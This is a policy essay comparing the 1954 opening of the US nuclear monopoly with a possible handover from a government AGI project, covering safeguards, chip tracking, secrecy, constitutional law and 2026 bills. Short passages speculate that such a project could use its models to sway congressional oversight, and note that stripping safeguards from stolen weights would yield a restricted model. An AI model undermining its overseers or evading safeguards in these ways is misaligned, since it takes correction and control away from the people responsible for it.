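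Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, take the 1954 Act as a model for AI policy in *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025). They credit the Act with letting private companies commercialise nuclear technology under a single federal regulator, and want similarly clear, central rules for AI so that the United States can stay ahead of China.

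The article's lesson is about how to regulate an industry that is already private. In 1954, Congress also had to decide what private companies could own and which secrets they could see, whereas AI companies do not need such permission today. The article also praises having a single regulator without addressing the AEC's conflict of interest as both promoter and regulator.

In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) recommends that government work on AI use the system in which companies and universities run the Department of Energy's seventeen national laboratories under contract. Poneman favors this system partly because the government has long experience of protecting nuclear secrets, going back to the 1946 Act. Private firms would work on AI for the government, much as General Electric ran Hanford, but would not gain the right to develop the technology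 for themselves.

Almost nobody has argued that the 1954 Act is a precedent for ending an AGI monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four subjects: the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Ending a state monopoly is not among them. One of the 43 works might mention it in passing, but it has not become a subject of research.

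Several of the works that Hatz reviewed discuss a related case, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. This would have replaced a national monopoly with an international one. Another work, "Chips for Peace", borrows from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. It proposes regulating advanced AI domestically, sharing the benefits abroad, and restricting supplies to countries that do not take part.

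The neglect is understandable, because no AGI monopoly exists yet. Many people who study a single project also expect AGI to change the world so much that planning an ordinary handover to companies may seem pointless. But if a government started such a project, the exit terms would be easier to negotiate at the beginning, while companies still had the staff and computing power the project needed.

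## Whether the 1954 transition could be repeated for AGI

In 1954 Congress opened a state monopoly on a dangerous technology to licensed private companies and kept the bombs for the government. If a government ever runs a single AGI project, someone will probably suggest ending it the same way. Almost nobody has made this argument in print. Its premises are therefore a reconstruction, and most of the comparisons with AI are inferences from the history, not conclusions that experts have published. The argument needs six things to be true:

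1. Congress can make the project give up its monopoly.
2. The government can permit civilian uses of AGI without permitting dangerous ones.
3. It can keep track of a scarce physical input, as it did with plutonium and enriched uranium.
4. Capable companies are ready to take over the work.
5. Secrecy no longer protects much.
6. There is time to pass a law and set up a regulator.

If Congress cannot force the project to give up control, the monopoly stays. If one of the other conditions does not hold, the government could still open the field, but the result might be dangerous or leave a single company in charge.

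### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

Many writers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI, and Hatz collects their objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems and makes ambitious policies easier to discuss. Researchers can also learn from finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. These are good reasons to study the 1954 Act, but Hatz accepts that the two technologies would have to be much more alike for a policy to be transferred directly.

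The objection that nuclear technology was narrow and military is weaker here than in comparisons with the bomb, because Congress was opening power reactors, which had a civilian purpose. But those reactors produced only electricity for sale, which coal plants already supplied. Companies could use AGI in almost any business, so Congress would have far more to decide.

### Whether the project would let go

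The AEC gave up its monopoly on reactors willingly. Congress could also have insisted, because the AEC needed money from Congress every year. Twenty years later, Congress abolished the agency. An AGI project that relied on government money would start out just as dependent on Congress.

Congress might lose some of its control over an AGI project if the project succeeded. The project could sell its services and stop needing appropriations. It could also use its models to draft testimony, predict votes and answer critics, an advantage the AEC did not get from making plutonium. The Joint Committee's members learned enough about reactors over the years to question the AEC's engineers, but the overseers of an AGI project might need the project's own AI to understand what it was doing. Although this is speculation about a system that does not exist, it suggests that Congress would have the least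 control after the project succeeded, when the question of opening the field would come up.

Congress might not be in control. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, which removed them from public use. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress argues that this step, together with an unpublished "voluntary framework" that the administration finalised in August, amounts to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The Center, a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Eisenhower needed a new statute to open reactors to private industry because an earlier one had kept it out. A president who had built an AGI monopoly through contracts and export controls could end or keep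 it without asking Congress.

The early atomic years give some reason to think the transition could be repeated. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a 2021 study that Hatz reviews, found that between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly to an international body. Those plans failed, partly because of Cold War tensions and worries about sovereignty. The domestic opening of 1954 succeeded, perhaps because it did not require trusting a rival power. A handover from an AGI project to American companies would have the same advantage.

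### One model in two versions

Congress could license private reactors and ban private bombs because the two were physically different. Uranium enriched to a few per cent cannot explode like a bomb, and turning it, or the plutonium it produces, into a weapon takes more equipment and expertise. The separation was imperfect, as India's 1974 nuclear test showed, but inspectors at least had facilities and materials to look for.

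Anthropic has tried to separate the uses of a single AI model. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), explained how the safeguards worked. When a user asked Fable about certain topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The safeguards blocked some harmless requests because Anthropic had set them cautiously to release the model quickly.

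These arrangements resemble the AEC's access permits, since the supplier checks who is asking and why before it gives access to the more sensitive material. They are the best evidence that a government could allow wide use of a powerful model while restricting its most dangerous abilities to people it had vetted.

However, the two products differ only in their safeguards. A thief who copied Fable's weights and managed to strip out the safeguards would have something close to Mythos, whereas a power company with reactor fuel was much further from having a bomb. The skills overlap too, because finding a flaw in a program is the same task whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it. The Commerce Department at first treated the models alike, restricting both on 12 June, three days after their release, although Fable later returned to general use.

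Separate versions also deal mainly with misuse. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, also lists malfunctions, including loss of human control, and wider effects on society, such as mass job displacement. A model that acts against its developer's intentions could do so even when its user is a carefully vetted hospital. Congress could define an atomic weapon and forbid people to make one, but with AGI it would also have to consider what a permitted system might do without being asked.

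### Chips and weights

The AEC licensed plutonium down to fractions of a milligram. Plutonium is easier to measure than anything in AI, though the specialised chips that train models come closest. Hatz finds that several governance proposals treat these chips much as nuclear policy treats fissile material, as a choke point that governments can control.

A rough calculation shows why. Forethought's draft treaty would restrict training runs of more than 10^27 computing operations. Suppose that a chip usefully performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, an illustrative figure. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10^21. A company would then need roughly 290,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time:

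10^27 ÷ (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 290,000

An inspector could hardly miss a data centre of that size. But chips ten times faster would cut the number needed to 29,000, and better training methods could produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. The regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changed much more slowly.

Companies can also lose track of chips. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings in early December about Nvidia chips that reportedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had not known of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Better records might have helped, but governments have had far less time to practise accounting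 for chips than for uranium.

Model weights are much harder to control than nuclear material. An audit can reveal a theft of uranium because the owner's stock shrinks, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The government could recall its fuel from a reactor, but it could not be sure of recovering every copy of a file. Running a stolen model also takes far fewer chips than training one. Tracking chips could therefore limit who trained new frontier models, and perhaps how many copies they ran, but it would do little to control a model that had already been stolen.

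### Companies that existed before the monopoly

In 1954 the companies that understood reactors had mostly learned about them from the government. In a federal AGI monopoly, the government would instead start by learning mostly from companies. The Center for American Progress names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders in the United States, with Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also developing frontier models.

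AI companies need little encouragement to release their technology. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working towards general release as fast as it could. The AEC, by contrast, had to lend utilities fuel and pay for much of their research before they would build reactors.

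AI therefore compares well with 1954 on this point, at least when a monopoly begins, but the comparison would get worse with time. To be a monopoly, the project would have to take over the leading companies' staff and chips or stop those companies from training frontier models. After eight years, a company outside the project would have lost most of its experts, and one that had worked inside as a contractor would be far ahead, as General Electric and Westinghouse were.

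The excluded companies would also have claims that no utility had in 1954. If the government had taken their models or data centres, they could ask for their return or for compensation. A law ending the project would have to settle who owned the improvements government scientists had made.

Having several companies ready to compete also carries risks. Stafford and colleagues, in a 2022 model of technology races that Hatz reviews, found that closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous and that spending on safety could increase the overall risk if it encouraged developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A government that had created a single project to stop a race might restart it by licensing five nearly equal companies at once.

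### What secrecy would still protect

Supporters of the 1954 Act could point to Soviet and British progress as a sign that the old secrecy rules were holding back American companies more than foreign governments. AI is in a similar position. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months.

Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, which Hatz also covers, supports this premise. Ord describes how Soviet spying undermined the project's security. He concludes that even if AI developers matched the security at Los Alamos, their key ideas would leak at a similar rate and rival teams would stay close behind. In that case, an AGI project would lose little by letting American companies see its research.

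A few months could matter more in AI than they did with reactors, though, especially if AI systems were doing much of the research on their own successors. Leading companies now sell access to their models and publish some of their methods, and competitors can study both. A closed government project would give competitors less to study, so its lead might be larger than the present gap. This is a guess, and Ord's evidence counts against it.

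A single secret can also matter a great deal. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists early in the Second World War withheld a report showing that graphite was an excellent reactor moderator. German scientists, who had rejected graphite because of their own faulty measurements, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough for their key experiments. Leo Szilard led the campaign for withholding such results, but according to Hatz, Katja Grace's 2015 study of his efforts found limited or ambiguous success at best.

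The value of keeping a secret depends on who doesn't already know it. Declassifying the chemistry of spent fuel probably gave little new information to the Soviet Union, which was already making plutonium, but helped countries that were further behind. Similarly, AI research that a rival government has already stolen might still be new to a criminal group. Such leaks are therefore a better argument for giving vetted companies access to a project's files than for publishing them.

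### The time available

Congress opened reactors to private owners eight years after it created the monopoly, and it let them own their fuel ten years after that. AEC staff began drafting the 1954 law fifteen months before Eisenhower signed it, and the first access permits followed almost eight months after the signing. These delays did little harm because the technology also developed slowly. No utility ordered a reactor on economic grounds until the end of 1963, so the AEC had nine years to learn from prototypes.

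Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 9 November it had replaced them twice and cut the price by a fifth. According to Anthropic, the newest version solved two open problems in black hole physics and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If the company kept releasing models at that rate, it would release about six new versions while Congress drafted and passed a law as quickly as it did in 1954.

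Governments can impose restrictions quickly, as the Commerce Department did in June. Setting up a regulator takes longer, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. A single project could allow some time for this by slowing its own work, which is one of Forethought's main reasons for wanting a single project.

An AGI project is unlikely to have time for a long, careful handover once secrecy has lost its value. It can safely slow down only if its rivals are far behind, and in that case its secrets are still worth keeping. If rivals are close enough to make secrecy pointless, they could catch up or overtake it during the handover. Congress did not face this choice in 1954. Foreign scientists already knew a good deal about atomic energy, but commercial reactors were developing so slowly that the United States could take its time.

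### The instruments of 1954 applied to AI

Each of the main tools Congress used to open atomic energy has a possible counterpart in AI. The counterparts below are inferences, not existing proposals for ending an AGI project.

| Instrument | AI counterpart | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Federal title to fuel | The government owns the model weights and lets companies use them | Ownership does not reveal theft or bring back copies |
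| Reactor licences | Licences to train large models and to release them | Tests may miss dangerous abilities, and a licensee can change a model much faster than a reactor |
| Access permits | Vetted companies read the project's research | A reader may be able to reproduce a method without any controlled material except chips |
| Temporary compulsory patent licences | Companies use the contractors' inventions for a royalty | Much of the valuable knowledge is unpatented know-how |
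| Federal indemnity | The government pays for damage above a set amount | Nobody can estimate the worst loss, and the cover may encourage risk |

Federal title might work better for AI than the table suggests if the weights never left government data centres. Utilities had to take physical possession of their fuel, but a company can use an AI model over a network without holding a copy. The project could sell access to many companies and cut off any that misused it. These companies could build products on the model, much as utilities sold electricity from leased uranium, but they would not be developing AGI themselves, so the project would keep its monopoly on the most important work.

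Licensing is difficult partly because regulators need enough staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this point about a framework proposed by OpenAI, which would require developers to submit new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to test every frontier model in time.

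The Institute also worries about undefined terms. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report. The AEC went years without defining "the health and safety of the public", but it was licensing a handful of reactors that took years to build.

Indemnity seems the least suitable of the five. The government offered it in 1957 because companies would not run reactors without it. AI companies have released powerful models without a comparable guarantee, so a promise to cover their losses would mostly remove a reason for caution. Indemnity might make more sense if Congress first made them liable for much larger damages than they face now.

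### Constitutional limits

A law that opened AGI to private firms would have to say what they could build and what they could publish. Courts are likely to be more tolerant of the first kind of rule. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop speech before it happens, which lawyers call prior restraint, and Mark and Scher distinguish two forms of it:

- In an administrative restraint, a developer needs approval to release a model but has procedural protections. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this even if they regarded AI models as speech.
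- In a classic restraint, the government forbids publication outright, for example by classifying research. Courts presume this unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

Mark and Scher also consider which parts of a model count as speech. They draw on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program abroad. A district court treated the program as expression. On appeal, in their reading, the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code, the form of a program that only machines read. They compare model weights to object code because people don't discuss trillions of parameters individually. Engineers write, read and argue about training algorithms, so the First Amendment probably protects those.

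The case is not binding precedent, and the Supreme Court has never settled how far the First Amendment covers software. Later courts have considered how expressive and how functional a piece of code is. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could probably license the training and release of models, but it would have more trouble stopping someone from describing how to build one. This would be a problem for a regulator if a well-equipped company could copy the method from the description alone.

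Mark and Scher call the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but it is a fairly weak one in court. The government's one case against a private publisher, over the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive*, ended before an appeals court could rule. A judge might find it much harder to see an immediate and irreparable threat in a paper about training methods, particularly while experts disagreed about the danger.

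The constitutional problem would probably grow as the monopoly ended. Scientists in a government project would have agreed to keep its secrets, but independent companies would have made no such promise about research they paid for themselves. The government could therefore lose some of its legal power over what developers published if it licensed private development. No court has ruled on this, so it is an inference from the general doctrine.

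Any licensing system would also need clear authority from Congress, because under the major questions doctrine an agency cannot decide matters of great economic or political importance without it. Mark and Scher conclude that this would require a new law. On that view, the administration's 2026 arrangements look vulnerable to a legal challenge, especially as the President's executive order of 2 June said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. But a company that wants the government's approval for its next model has good reason not to sue.

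Finally, Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that everyone knows what procedure the government owes the developer. Congress could have made this clearer in 1954, as the long dispute over the construction permit for the Detroit breeder reactor showed.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Three bills, none of which has become law, would give the government a statutory role in frontier AI. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

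The oldest of the three bills is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes that version, which would have let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, and would have stopped states from passing certain new AI laws. Under the July text, the government would license independent organisations to check the largest developers, and each violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill and dropped the limits on stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, which Hashim and colleagues consider the least prescriptive of the three because it sets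 no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, announced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), comes closest to the 1954 licences. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organisations to do the checking. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration is already doing.

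The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Jacobs objects that AI companies currently "write their own rules", and Maloy wants outsiders to check their work (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

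Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, nearly the reverse of the protection Congress gave reactor companies in 1957.

The draft also goes beyond the 1954 Act by allowing CAISI to limit how fast capabilities grow and to require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The AEC could refuse to license a reactor, but it had no general power to slow progress in reactor design. If a government created an AGI project mainly to control the pace of development, a power like this might give it some of the same control without a monopoly.

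Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for eighteen months, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. In about the same length of time after Eisenhower signed the 1954 Act, the AEC issued several hundred access permits and received its first applications to build power reactors.

Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Center for American Progress objects to leaving such decisions to the President, who could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's. It wants public disclosure, judicial review, and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule a restriction. An ordinary law could provide the first two, but after *INS v. Chadha*, Congress could overrule a restriction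 only by passing another law.

These bills regulate companies that already exist, and they contain no plan for creating or ending a single AGI project. They could still make it easier to end one. In 1954 hardly anyone outside the monopoly and its contractors knew enough to license reactors. If Congress set up an AI regulator while the industry was still private, a later project could hand its work back to companies that an independent body already licensed. That would depend on the government keeping the regulator separate from the project and giving the regulator's staff enough access to stay up to date.
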